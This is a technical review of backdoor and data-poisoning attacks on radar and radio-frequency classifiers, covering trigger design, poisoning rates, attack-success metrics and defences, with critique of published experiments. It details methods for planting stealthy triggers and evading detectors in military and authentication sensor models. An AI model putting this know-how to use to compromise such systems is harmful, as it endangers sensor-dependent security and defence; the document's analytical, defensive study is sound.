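# Backdoor and Poisoning Attacks on Radar and Radio-Frequency Signal Classifiers

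## What is a backdoor in a sensor classifier, and how is its success measured?

A backdoor is a hidden rule inside a trained machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose in advance when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant the rule through data poisoning, which means tampering with the model's training examples. Most backdoor research concerns photographs, but a smaller literature covers classifiers that use sensor data to identify how a radio signal carries its data, which vehicle a radar has detected, or what movement a sensor has recorded. The published attacks on these classifiers are the main evidence on a more consequential case, models that detect missile launches from sensor data or classify objects that a radar is tracking. Interpreting these attacks correctly depends on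 a few definitions, which differ between some papers.

### What the classifier receives

A classifier takes a measurement and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written $\theta$. Developers set them using examples $x_i$ whose correct class, the label $y_i$, somebody has already recorded. A loss function $\ell$ turns each wrong or hesitant answer into a penalty, and training looks for the parameters that make the total penalty small:

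$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The software lowers this sum in many small steps. Developers then check accuracy on examples they kept out of training. The procedure doesn't check whether a label is true or whether a pattern means anything, so the model can learn any regularity that lowers the sum.

Sensor classifiers mostly take one of four kinds of input. One is a series of I/Q samples. A radio receiver records a signal at each instant as two numbers, I and Q. The signal's amplitude is $\sqrt{I^2+Q^2}$, and its phase is the angle of the point $(I,Q)$. A modulation classifier, which identifies how a signal encodes its data, takes a short run of these samples. *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) describes an early attack on such a classifier. It used runs of 128 samples,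 so each example was a 128-by-2 grid of numbers. RF fingerprinting, which identifies an individual transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware, can start from the same kind of data.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving platform and combines the echoes from many positions into one image. Each pixel holds a strength and a phase. Users can discard the phase and keep a grey-scale picture, as Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*. The picture looks grainy because each pixel covers many small reflectors, whose echoes reinforce or cancel one another depending on tiny differences in distance. This grain, called speckle, appears even over a uniform field. It multiplies the true brightness by a random factor instead of adding to it, so bright areas fluctuate more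 than dark ones.

A high-resolution range profile (HRRP) is simpler because it is a single row of numbers. A radar with bandwidth $B$ can separate reflectors about $c/2B$ apart along its line of sight, where $c$ is the speed of light. At 500 MHz that distance is 30 centimetres, so a nine-metre vehicle seen end-on spans about thirty cells of that length. The echo strengths in those cells are its profile. The profile changes when the vehicle turns a few degrees, so a recogniser needs examples from many angles.

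Radars that monitor people or traffic often produce range-Doppler or range-angle maps, which plot an object's distance from the radar against its speed or direction. The change in an echo's phase from pulse to pulse gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar (its Doppler shift), and comparing the echo across several receiving antennas gives its direction. A gesture classifier takes a sequence of these maps as input, much like a short video.

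### How the rule gets in

The idea dates from 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits (*BadNets*). *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) proposed much the same idea at about the same time. The basic attack has not changed since. The attacker chooses a target class, takes some training examples from other classes, adds the trigger to each and gives them the target class's label. After training runs as usual, the attacker presents an input that carries the trigger.

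Gu and his co-authors used a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger. They tested the single pixel on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than with an honestly trained network. Even in the least successful attack, the network assigned all but 0.09% of triggered images to the attacker's class.

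Written out, training on the mixed data minimises a sum of two losses:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),t\big)$$

Here $C$ is the set of examples the attacker left unaltered, $P$ is the set the attacker altered, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, and $t$ is the target class. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, writes the same objective with error rates instead of losses and adds a third term for how easily a person or a program could spot the altered examples. If the attacker only supplies data, every example counts equally, so $\lambda$ is $|P|/|C|$. With 1% of the data altered, the clean term therefore has 99 times the weight of the triggered term. An attacker who runs the training can choose $\lambda$ freely. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), which studies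 models that many parties train jointly, accordingly treats the backdoor as an optimisation over both clean and triggered inputs.

Training on such a lopsided sum still installs the rule because the two terms hardly compete. If clean examples never contain the trigger, parameters that respond to it do not raise the penalty on clean data. Since nothing else accounts for the strange labels on the altered examples, detecting the trigger is usually the easiest way to lower their penalty. Gu and his co-authors first imagine two separate networks, an ordinary classifier and a trigger detector that can override it. An attacker cannot normally add a second network, because the user fixes the design, but the experiments showed that one standard network can do both jobs. Inside the digit classifier, the team found first-layer filters devoted to the trigger. In a later network for traffic signs, they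 found no such filters, but groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

Theoretical results are consistent with this. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs a family of models can memorise on top of a correct classifier. It proves that some such capacity on triggered inputs is enough for a backdoor to exist, and that the attacker cannot succeed without any. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) solves a small model exactly. In that model, the loss of clean accuracy grows only with the square of the poisoned fraction, so it is tiny when the fraction is small, while attack success rises much sooner as the fraction increases. In the case it plots, clean accuracy stays near 93% throughout. With the stronger of two trigger settings,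 a model that can learn the trigger as a feature passes 50% attack success at about a tenth of the poisoned fraction that a linear model needs.

All of this depends on the trigger being absent from clean data. BadNets confirmed that the corner it used was dark in every clean digit. Radar and radio data have few blank regions because speckle and receiver noise appear throughout, and a trigger that resembles ordinary distortion will sometimes occur in clean data by chance. The two terms then compete. The digit experiments cannot show how much this matters for a given sensor, so it has to be measured.

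### Evasion, and poisoning that only lowers accuracy

An evasion attack alters the input at test time without interfering with training. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes how the attacker normally computes a separate small change for each input, using knowledge of the target model or a similar one. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), for example, warps SAR images of military vehicles until a recogniser misclassifies them. Such attacks exploit a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and can then reuse one pattern on many inputs without computing anything at test time. *Intelligent radar image recognition countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2023) mostly collects evasion attacks on SAR images and range profiles, which show that these recognisers are fragile but not that they can be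 backdoored.

An attacker can also poison data simply to damage the model, for instance by mislabelling so many examples that it becomes useless. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and notes that a drop in ordinary performance figures usually reveals it. A backdoor barely changes those figures. Xiang and his co-authors conclude that accuracy on a validation set, the held-out data on which a user checks a model, is not a reliable way to detect a backdoor.

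This stealth requires the attacker to act both during training and at test time. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training data and test data. With a sensor, the attacker can control test data by editing the recording after the sensor has made it, or by using a physical trigger, which is an object or transmission that the sensor itself measures. Many papers edit recordings and only discuss physical triggers.

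### What the attacker controls

An attacker with limited access contributes a few examples to a data set that someone else compiles. If someone else also labels the examples, the attacker may have to work with correct labels. This is the clean-label setting, and according to NIST, such attacks typically need more altered examples.

An attacker may instead control only the labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested an existing attack of this kind on a standard set of 50,000 small photographs. Changing 3% of the labels and none of the images caused the classifier to assign 99.7% of triggered images from the chosen source class to the attacker's class, and lowered clean accuracy by about three percentage points. An organisation that collects its own sensor data but pays a contractor to label them is exposed to this kind of attack.

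An attacker who runs the training can do much more. In the outsourcing scenario in BadNets, by Gu and colleagues, the user sends off the data and network design and gets back finished parameters. The trainer may add examples, change the learning settings or write parameters directly, provided the returned model passes the user's accuracy check. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a pre-trained model, which a user downloads and adapts to a new task with fresh data. Gu and colleagues tested this by backdooring a classifier of American traffic signs and retraining its final layers on clean Swedish ones. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The backdoor survived in a weakened form, since the trigger caused extra errors but the experiment did not steer signs into one chosen class.

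Li and colleagues observe that, along this scale, the attacker can do more and the defender can do less. A victim of poisoned data can still clean the data set and retrain, while someone who can only query a finished model over the internet cannot modify it.

Which of these situations is realistic depends on the industry. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% of the AI practitioners surveyed said they fine-tune third-party models, and 24.3% said they use no third-party models. Builders of military radar may well work differently. The paper also notes that few backdoor papers assume less than 3% altered data, and calls for more that do.

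### Counting success

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model puts in the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gives it as a conditional probability:

$$\Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big]$$

The condition after the bar matters more than it looks. An invented example shows why.

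Suppose a radar recogniser is trained on 3,000 images, 300 from each of ten vehicle classes, A to J. An attacker wants vehicles of class B to pass as class A, so they add a trigger to 30 images of B and relabel them A. That is 10% of class B but 1% of the data set. A tester then adds the trigger to 200 test images from every class. The model labels 190 of the 200 images of B as A, along with 890 of the 1,600 from classes C to J and 196 of the 200 from A itself. If the trigger had no effect, the model would still label the same 196 images of A correctly, and ordinary confusion between vehicles would lead it to label 2 images of B and 16 from C to J as A.

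| What the tester counts | Working backdoor | Useless trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from the nine other classes | 1,080 of 1,800 = 60.0% | 18 of 1,800 = 1.0% |
| All triggered inputs, class A included | 1,276 of 2,000 = 63.8% | 214 of 2,000 = 10.7% |
| Successes from other classes, divided by the whole test set | 1,080 of 2,000 = 54.0% | 18 of 2,000 = 0.9% |
| Inputs from class B only | 190 of 200 = 95.0% | 2 of 200 = 1.0% |

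Counting images that already belong to class A, the attacker's target, inflates the measured success rate, because the recogniser correctly assigns them to A without the trigger's help. With ten classes of equal size, a trigger that has no effect would appear to succeed about a tenth of the time. With two, it would appear to succeed about half the time, which seriously distorts results for yes-or-no detectors.

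Published definitions of attack success rate include most of those in the table. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) divides by the whole test set, so even a perfect attack scores only 90% with ten equal classes. Dey and Islam count only the source class. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, describe the rate as the share of triggered inputs that the model misclassifies, whether or not it assigns them to the target class. Counting one source class is sensible if the attacker cares only about that class, but the same model can score 95% on that basis and 60% over all other classes. Backdoors are known to affect classes that the attacker never poisoned, which Xiang and his co-authors, using an existing term, call "collateral damage".

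Even when attack success is counted correctly, a model without a backdoor can score above zero. Dey and Islam measured how often a network trained on correctly labelled data still put triggered images in the target class. It classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. Radar classifiers have to distinguish vehicles that look at least as alike, so a success rate of 10% means little until the same trigger has been tested on a clean model. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* also measures the success rate with a wrong trigger, which should be zero. If it isn't, the model may be reacting to any disturbance.

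The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. Papers calculate it with different denominators, so the denominator needs to be stated. Li and colleagues divide by the whole training set, while Xu and colleagues divide by the benign examples. The difference is negligible at 1%, but when half the data are poisoned, the first method gives 50% and the second gives 100%. Gu and his co-authors kept the originals and added altered copies, so a nominal 10% is only 9.1% of the enlarged set. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu are less clear about the denominator, reporting success above 90% after altering "100 samples (10% of all samples)". Their data hold 1,000 examples of each modulation at each noise level, and the test involved two modulations, so the 10% figure fits one modulation at one noise level. The same 100 samples would be 5% of both modulations and under 1% of all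 eleven at that level.

Clean accuracy can also be misleading because it is an average. One of the BadNets traffic-sign networks, with a picture of a bomb as its trigger, scored 87.1% on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. On clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, the scores were 76.3% and 88.3%, respectively. Checking each class separately would have given a user reason to investigate.

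### The data sets that recur

Most of the radio work uses RadioML, a family of public data sets of simulated and recorded signals. The 2020 review *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* lists the 2016 and 2018 versions as the data for many attacks. The 2016 version that Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used has 220,000 examples, 1,000 for each combination of 11 modulations and 20 signal-to-noise ratios, which run from −20 to 18 decibels in steps of two. At −20 decibels the noise has a hundred times the power of the signal and no classifier does well, so an accuracy or success figure on RadioML means little without the signal-to-noise ratio.

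The standard SAR dataset is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the defence research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratory produced in 1995 and 1996. Each image shows one military vehicle in the centre. Ramirez and colleagues assembled an eleven-class version with 3,112 training images, between 233 and 299 per class. Thirty altered images of the T-72 tank would be 10% of its class and just under 1% of the set, close to the invented example above. The radar's viewing angle differs by only two degrees between training and test images, which makes the test fairly easy. Images of the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 come from a different site from those of the other eight classes, which Ramirez and colleagues warn may skew results. *SRAW-Attack* notes that background clutter influences SAR recognisers' decisions. A network may therefore be relying on the background as well as the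 vehicle, and both clean accuracy and attack success on MSTAR could be different on other terrain.

Work on other sensors often uses the UCR archive, a collection of 128 time-series data sets hosted by the University of California, Riverside. The data range from heartbeats to hand movements, and each set has a fixed split into training and test data. Many sets are very small. GunPoint, where the task is to distinguish a person drawing a replica gun from a person pointing a finger, has 50 training examples, so a 10% poisoning rate means five altered recordings.

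## What has been shown against classifiers of radio signals?

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu built the earliest backdoor on a radio classifier in 2019, and researchers still use it as a baseline. They consider a receiver that authenticates signals by their modulation, accepting one permitted modulation and rejecting all others. The attacker wants the receiver to accept a signal with a forbidden modulation, and can alter some of the training data but has no access to the finished model.

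### A phase shift as the trigger

The trigger is a rotation of the whole signal in the I/Q plane. The attacker multiplies each of an example's 128 points $(I,Q)$ by the same matrix:

$$G_\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & \sin\alpha \\ -\sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix}$$

The angle is written as $\alpha$ because $\theta$ already stands for the model's parameters. With $\alpha = 30°$, the point $(1, 0)$ moves to $(0.87, -0.50)$. Its distance from the origin is still 1, so its phase has changed but its amplitude has not. Rotating all 128 points shifts the phase of the whole example without changing its power, so Davaslioglu and Sagduyu expect checks on the signal-to-noise ratio to miss the rotation. They consider a wide range of angles and state that a small one is enough, but they do not report results separately for each angle.

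The main test has two classes, 8PSK and QAM16. 8PSK encodes data in eight phases evenly spaced around a circle. QAM16 uses sixteen points in a four-by-four grid, so both amplitude and phase vary. The attacker rotates some QAM16 examples and relabels them as 8PSK, the target class. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu trained on 80% of the data, tested on the rest and averaged the results over 50 runs. With 100 altered examples, the attack success rate was above 90% at every signal-to-noise ratio.

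The poisoning rate that Davaslioglu and Sagduyu give as 10% is probably 12.5% of the relevant training data, since their defence tests equate 48 altered examples per label with 6%, which implies a base of 800 examples per label. They also measured clean accuracy with 400 altered examples, half of that base, and it stayed very close to the accuracy of a model trained on unaltered data.

The attack's success at the lowest signal-to-noise ratios may have little to do with the trigger. When noise hides the modulation completely, a classifier does best by always choosing the more common label in its training data, and relabelling QAM16 examples as 8PSK makes that label 8PSK. A model that always answered 8PSK would give the attacker 100% success and have 50% clean accuracy, the same as a model without a backdoor would get by guessing. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu report clean accuracy averaged over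 both modulations, which cannot reveal this bias. The results at high signal-to-noise ratios are stronger evidence, because a model without a backdoor can distinguish the modulations there and a general bias towards 8PSK would lower the average. However, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu do not report, as a control, how often a model without a backdoor mistakes rotated QAM16 for 8PSK.

### Would the shift survive an unknown channel?

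The phase of a received signal depends on the path it took. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so moving the transmitter 1.6 centimetres further away shifts the phase by about 45 degrees. The transmitter and receiver also run on separate oscillators with no fixed phase relationship. A receiver therefore measures the sum of the channel's phase $\varphi$ and the trigger angle $\alpha$, and cannot separate the two without an outside reference.

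If $\varphi$ is equally likely to be any angle, then so is $\varphi + \alpha$, and rotated QAM16 signals have exactly the same distribution as unrotated ones. A classifier that labels 90% of the rotated signals as 8PSK must then also label 90% of the clean QAM16 signals as 8PSK. In that case, no choice of rotation angle or network could give both high attack success and normal clean accuracy.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu found both, so the phases in their data cannot have been spread evenly around the circle. This is slightly surprising, because *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) describes the examples in this data set as having random rotation, phase and channel response. But random angles may still cluster, and these seem to have done so. In one of the defence tests, adding random rotations lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 52%, which would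 not have happened if the phases had been evenly spread.

The channel model in the 2019 paper is $y = Hx' + n$, where $x'$ is the transmitted signal, $H$ the effect of the channel and $n$ the noise. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu state that the attacker does not need to know $H$. However, they rotate examples that already include a simulated channel, and they do not describe drawing a new channel phase afterwards. A constant rotation gives the same result before or after a linear channel, but the attack depends on the test signals having the same uneven spread of phases as the training signals. The channel condition they vary is the noise level, so the experiment supports an attack on edited recordings with a fairly stable phase. It is much weaker evidence for an attack from a transmitter at an unknown distance, or against a receiver that estimates and corrects the phase before classifying.

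Some data sets would be a harder test for attacks that use a fixed phase rotation as the trigger. *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments*, a 2020 paper, describes AugMod, a simulated data set that includes random phase shifts as an ordinary impairment. If those shifts cover the full circle, the trigger should fail.

Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, later reran the rotation attack as a baseline for their own trigger, which uses amplifier distortion. They simulated eleven modulations with fading and a phase offset for each received symbol. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, the rotation attack needed 12% of all symbols altered to reach 95% success. With 5% altered, success fell below 80% at low signal-to-noise ratios. The attack was weaker than the 2019 results suggest, although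 researchers have little reason to tune a rival method carefully. Salmi and Bogucka do not state how widely the phase offset varied, so their rerun does not settle the question about phase. They also cite the 2019 paper as having shown that a fading channel does not affect the triggers, but its experiment cannot support that claim.

### The defences tried in 2019

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu first tried to mask the trigger's rotation by rotating the training examples by random angles. Clean accuracy at 10 decibels fell from 80% to 52%, and to 37% when the receiver also rotated incoming signals at random. They do not state whether these figures come from the two-class test or from all eleven modulations. Eleven seems more likely, because 37% would be worse than guessing between two classes.

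Davaslioglu and Sagduyu conclude that random rotation is not an effective defence, but they report no attack success rate for the models trained this way. Their test therefore shows only that the defence lowered accuracy, and leaves open whether the backdoor survived. The loss of accuracy may also be particular to their set-up. *Data Augmentation for Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classification*, also from 2019, reports that rotating training signals for a different kind of network raised accuracy by 8% between −6 and −2 decibels and by about 2% at 4 decibels and above. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu also found the lowest accuracy when they rotated both training and test signals, which is odd because the two sets then matched. A defender would want to repeat their experiment before ruling out rotation.

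Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's second defence looks for outliers in the network's last hidden layer, the final set of internal values before the class scores. It divides each example's distance from the median by the median of all such distances, and marks the example as suspicious if the result is above 2. The measure rose as more examples were altered. With only 48 altered per label, however, the difference between clean and poisoned examples was not statistically significant, and a careful attacker would probably keep the number that low.

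The third defence appears far more successful. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu applied t-SNE to the same hidden-layer values. This method maps high-dimensional data into two or three dimensions while keeping similar points close together. With 80 poisoned examples, the clean and poisoned ones formed separate groups on the map. A support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two labelled groups, then told them apart with over 98% accuracy.

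Training this classifier requires examples already labelled as poisoned or clean, and a defender who had those labels could simply delete the poisoned examples. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu do not explain how a defender would get the labels. The accuracy is also less impressive if most of the examples were clean. If the test used all 1,600 training examples of the two modulations, calling every one of them clean would be 95% accurate. The experiment gives some reason to hope that a method without labels would find the same groups, but Davaslioglu and Sagduyu did not test one.

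### Fingerprinting with poisoned data alone

Attackers have more reason to target RF fingerprinting than modulation classifiers, because fingerprinting is often used to authenticate devices. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) present what they believe is the first backdoor attack on RF fingerprinting. In their scenario, users store I/Q recordings in the cloud, and the attacker alters 10% of the training set and relabels the altered recordings as coming from one target device. The attacker cannot change the training procedure or inspect the model.

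This attack changes one short stretch of the signal instead of rotating the whole signal. The attacker chooses the stretch using LIME, a method that blanks out parts of an input and records how a model's answer changes. Because the attacker has no access to the victim's model, they train a simple substitute and apply LIME to that. This assumes that the revealing part of a signal depends on the transmitter's hardware and not on the network that examines it. Each recording has 256 samples, and the trigger occupies the most influential run of 32. The trigger's values come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct signals, which supplies average features of signals from the device the recording is meant to imitate.

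Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran tests on three public Wi-Fi data sets. ORACLE has 128,000 recordings of 16 software-defined radios of the same model, WiSig has 102,945 recordings of 130 Wi-Fi cards, and CORES has 135,776 recordings of 58 cards. They also merged the three. The table gives their results for a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters along the signal. The last two columns show the results after the defender pruned the network and then retrained it on clean data.

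| Data set | Clean accuracy, honest training | Clean accuracy, poisoned training | Attack success rate | Success after normal retraining | Success after aggressive retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 93.9% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 63.8% |
| WiSig | 96.7% | 94.7% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 70.7% |
| CORES | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 47.1% |
| All three | 90.5% | 90.8% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 51.3% |

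The backdoor lowered clean accuracy on ORACLE by more than six percentage points. That drop could expose the attack, although a user who has only the poisoned data would not know what accuracy to expect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also collected 24,000 recordings of ten transmitters that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio protocol. The attack was effective on the raw LoRa signals too, but less so on spectrograms of them, which plot a signal's strength by time and frequency.

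On ORACLE, with the convolutional network and 10% of the data poisoned, cruder triggers succeeded almost as often as the more elaborate one. A large disturbance in the first eight samples, modelled on the bright corner pixels in BadNets, succeeded 97.1% of the time, and random noise in the stretch that LIME had chosen succeeded 97.5% of the time. The elaborate trigger was smaller, however, and harder to remove. On WiSig it still worked 70.7% of the time after aggressive retraining, against 39.2% for noise in the same place and 3.3% for the large disturbance.

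Triggers made of noise designed to resemble the channel's succeeded far more often against the convolutional network than against a GRU, a network that reads a signal step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The success rates were 92.1% and 15.7% on ORACLE, and 97.0% and 28.9% on CORES. Triggers that resemble ordinary distortion should be harder to learn, but only the GRU results fit that expectation.

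Several defences failed. An isolation forest, which looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest, flagged 17% of triggered ORACLE recordings and 16% of clean ones. On the LoRa data, it flagged 48% of triggered recordings and 44% of clean ones. STRIP, which superimposes other inputs on a suspicious one and checks whether the model's output stays unusually constant, did not detect the new trigger. Pruning, which removes neurons that clean data hardly activate, lowered the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points for the convolutional network on raw signals.

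Retraining helped only when the defender used five times the original learning rate, which changed the parameters more at each step. Even then, the attack still succeeded on 47% to 71% of raw signals against the convolutional network. The test also generously gives the defender a verified clean data set 30% as large as the training set. Such aggressive retraining might have damaged the model's ability to recognise devices. For the Wi-Fi data, Zhao, Wang and colleagues report only the attack success rate after retraining, so it is unclear whether the defender ends up with a usable model.

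### Backdoors in downloaded models

Instead of training a fingerprinting model from scratch, users may download an encoder, a network that turns each signal into a list of numbers called a representation. The developer trains the encoder on unlabelled signals through self-supervised learning, for example by making it fill in missing parts of a signal. Users then train a small classifier on top of the encoder with labelled signals from their own devices.

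Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, put the backdoor in the pre-trained encoder. The attacker retrains a clean encoder and publishes it as an improved version. The attacker knows nothing about the users' devices and has only a small set of unlabelled recordings from elsewhere, and adds triggers to 10% of them. A journal version, *Unveiling the Threat*, followed in April 2026.

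The attack works because of what the user's classifier receives. Write $h$ for the encoder, and suppose the classifier computes its class scores as $Wh(x) + b$, with $W$ and $b$ learned from the user's data. The attacker retrains the encoder with two aims. Clean signals should keep the representation that the honest encoder gave them, and every signal with trigger $j$ should get one fixed representation $e_j$. If the second aim succeeds, the scores for a triggered signal are

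$$W\,h(T_j(x)) + b \;\approx\; W e_j + b$$

where $T_j$ is the operation that adds the trigger. The right-hand side no longer contains $x$, so every signal with trigger $j$ gets the same answer, whichever device sent it. The attacker cannot know which device that will be, because it depends on a classifier that does not exist yet. Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore plant eight triggers with very different representations, in the hope that they will lead to different devices.

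They therefore count a triggered signal as a success if the model assigns it to any wrong device, which differs from the attack success rate used in the other experiments. Even a perfect attack, which makes the model name the same device every time, scores below 100% because that answer is correct when the signal comes from that device. With $K$ equally common devices, the ceiling is $1 - 1/K$. The table compares this ceiling with the lowest and highest results across nine combinations of encoder and signal format.

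| Data set | Devices | Ceiling for a constant answer | Triggered signals assigned to a wrong device | Different devices reached by eight triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 16 | 93.8% | 90.8–93.8% | 2–8 |
| WiSig | 130 | 99.2% | 89.7–98.8% | 5–8 |
| CORES | 58 | 98.3% | 87.3–97.3% | 3–8 |
| NetSTAR (LoRa) | 10 | 90.0% | 72.8–89.5% | 3–7 |
| The team's own LoRa set | 10 | 90.0% | 89.4–90.8% | 3–5 |

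Most results are close to the maximum, as expected if each trigger makes the classifier assign every signal to the same device. The last column is less favourable to the attacker, with eight triggers leading to only two devices in the worst case. The attack is therefore good at making identification fail, but much less reliable for impersonating a particular device.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues also ran the control missing from the 2019 experiment by adding the triggers to inputs for encoders without a backdoor. The triggers are noise patterns about 22 decibels weaker than the signal. Accuracy fell by less than six percentage points on every data set, so the triggers do very little on their own.

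Clean accuracy fell by more than one percentage point in only 11 of the 45 combinations of encoder, format and data set. The largest fall was from 61.3% to 55.7%, on ORACLE. Even without the attack, that encoder's classifier misidentified nearly four in ten clean signals, so a security team would probably not adopt it. Other encoders reached 97% on the same data.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues mainly tried fine-tuning as a defence, in which the user retrains part of the downloaded encoder on clean data. Similar retraining had weakened the traffic-sign backdoor in BadNets, but here the triggers kept working in most cases. The attack became slightly less successful on one fairly small encoder once fine-tuning covered 60% of its parameters. Larger encoders could also hold more triggers without losing accuracy. The researchers left out pruning followed by retraining because it can damage the abilities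 people download such models for. That is a fair practical concern, but it means they did not test the defence that had most weakened the attack on fingerprinting a year earlier. An isolation forest and STRIP found little sign of the triggers.

### One method for two tasks

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AT-GAN* that a static trigger is easy to detect, so they use machine learning to design an adaptive one for attacks on modulation classifiers. Their method is inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another is trained to detect them.

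Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification*, attacked both modulation classification and fingerprinting. They criticise the 2019 rotation as easy for existing outlier detectors to catch, though they don't test this. Their own trigger is a small disturbance $\delta$ to a tenth of the samples in each signal. Training adjusts the disturbance and the model's parameters together. In the notation used earlier for a poisoned training set, and leaving out a rescaling step, the objective is

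$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{x\in P}\Big[a\,\ell\big(f_\theta(T_\delta(x)),t\big)+b\,\lVert T_\delta(x)-x\rVert^2\Big]$$

The clean and triggered losses are standard. The last term is new and penalises large disturbances, while $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the terms. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker chooses a trigger and relies on the model to learn it. Here the trigger also changes to suit the model, which makes the attacker's task much easier.

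The backdoor described by Zhao, Tang and colleagues requires a powerful attacker. They assume one who works for a company that trains models for its customers and who has also installed malware on the customer's receiver to insert the trigger into incoming signals. An attacker with that much control over the receiver could perhaps change the classifier's output directly, so it is not obvious how much the backdoor adds.

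With this access, the attack almost always succeeded and barely changed accuracy on clean data. The modulation test used 98,304 signals with 24 modulations. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, and clean accuracy was between 92.1% and 92.5%, against 92.5% for a model trained without poisoning. The fingerprinting test used about 2.5 million recordings of 16 radios. Success was between 99.3% and 99.6%, and clean accuracy was between 97.7% and 98.6%, against 98.2% without poisoning. These results come from poisoning 10% of the training data, but success was already high and stable with 4% poisoned. They are averages over attacks that targeted each class in turn, so an unusually easy target cannot explain them.

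The models also passed two backdoor checks, STRIP and Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse finds the smallest change that would push inputs into each class and treats an unusually small one as a sign of a backdoor.

The signals were about as favourable as they could be. The modulation data had a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, and the fingerprinting data came from a single receiver two feet from the transmitters. Because the malware adds the trigger after reception, the trigger never has to pass through a channel. *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to an attack that leaves labels correct. The earlier attack in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2023) also left labels correct.

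Salmi and Bogucka describe the 2023 attack as transferable between modulation classification and fingerprinting. The procedure does transfer, but Zhao, Tang and colleagues learn a new trigger for each task and call the result application-specific. They do not test whether a trigger learned on one task affects the other.

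## What has been shown against radar target classifiers?

Researchers have published far less on backdoors in radar target classifiers than on those in radio classifiers. In 2023, Gao and colleagues knew of no public study of backdoors in radar image recognition. At least three have appeared since, all on SAR images.

### Searching for a trigger

Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, treat the choice of trigger as a search problem. An attacker wants a trigger that succeeds often but changes the image very little. These aims conflict, because a fainter trigger is usually harder for a network to learn. The attacker also needs the network to keep working on clean images. One way to write the problem is

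$$\max_T\; A(T), \qquad \min_T\; \lVert T(x)-x\rVert_2, \qquad \text{subject to}\;\; e(T)-e_0 \le \varepsilon$$

Here $A(T)$ is the attack success rate. The second quantity, the $L_2$ distance, is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. The backdoored network's error on clean images is $e(T)$, an honestly trained network's error is $e_0$, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error the attacker will tolerate.

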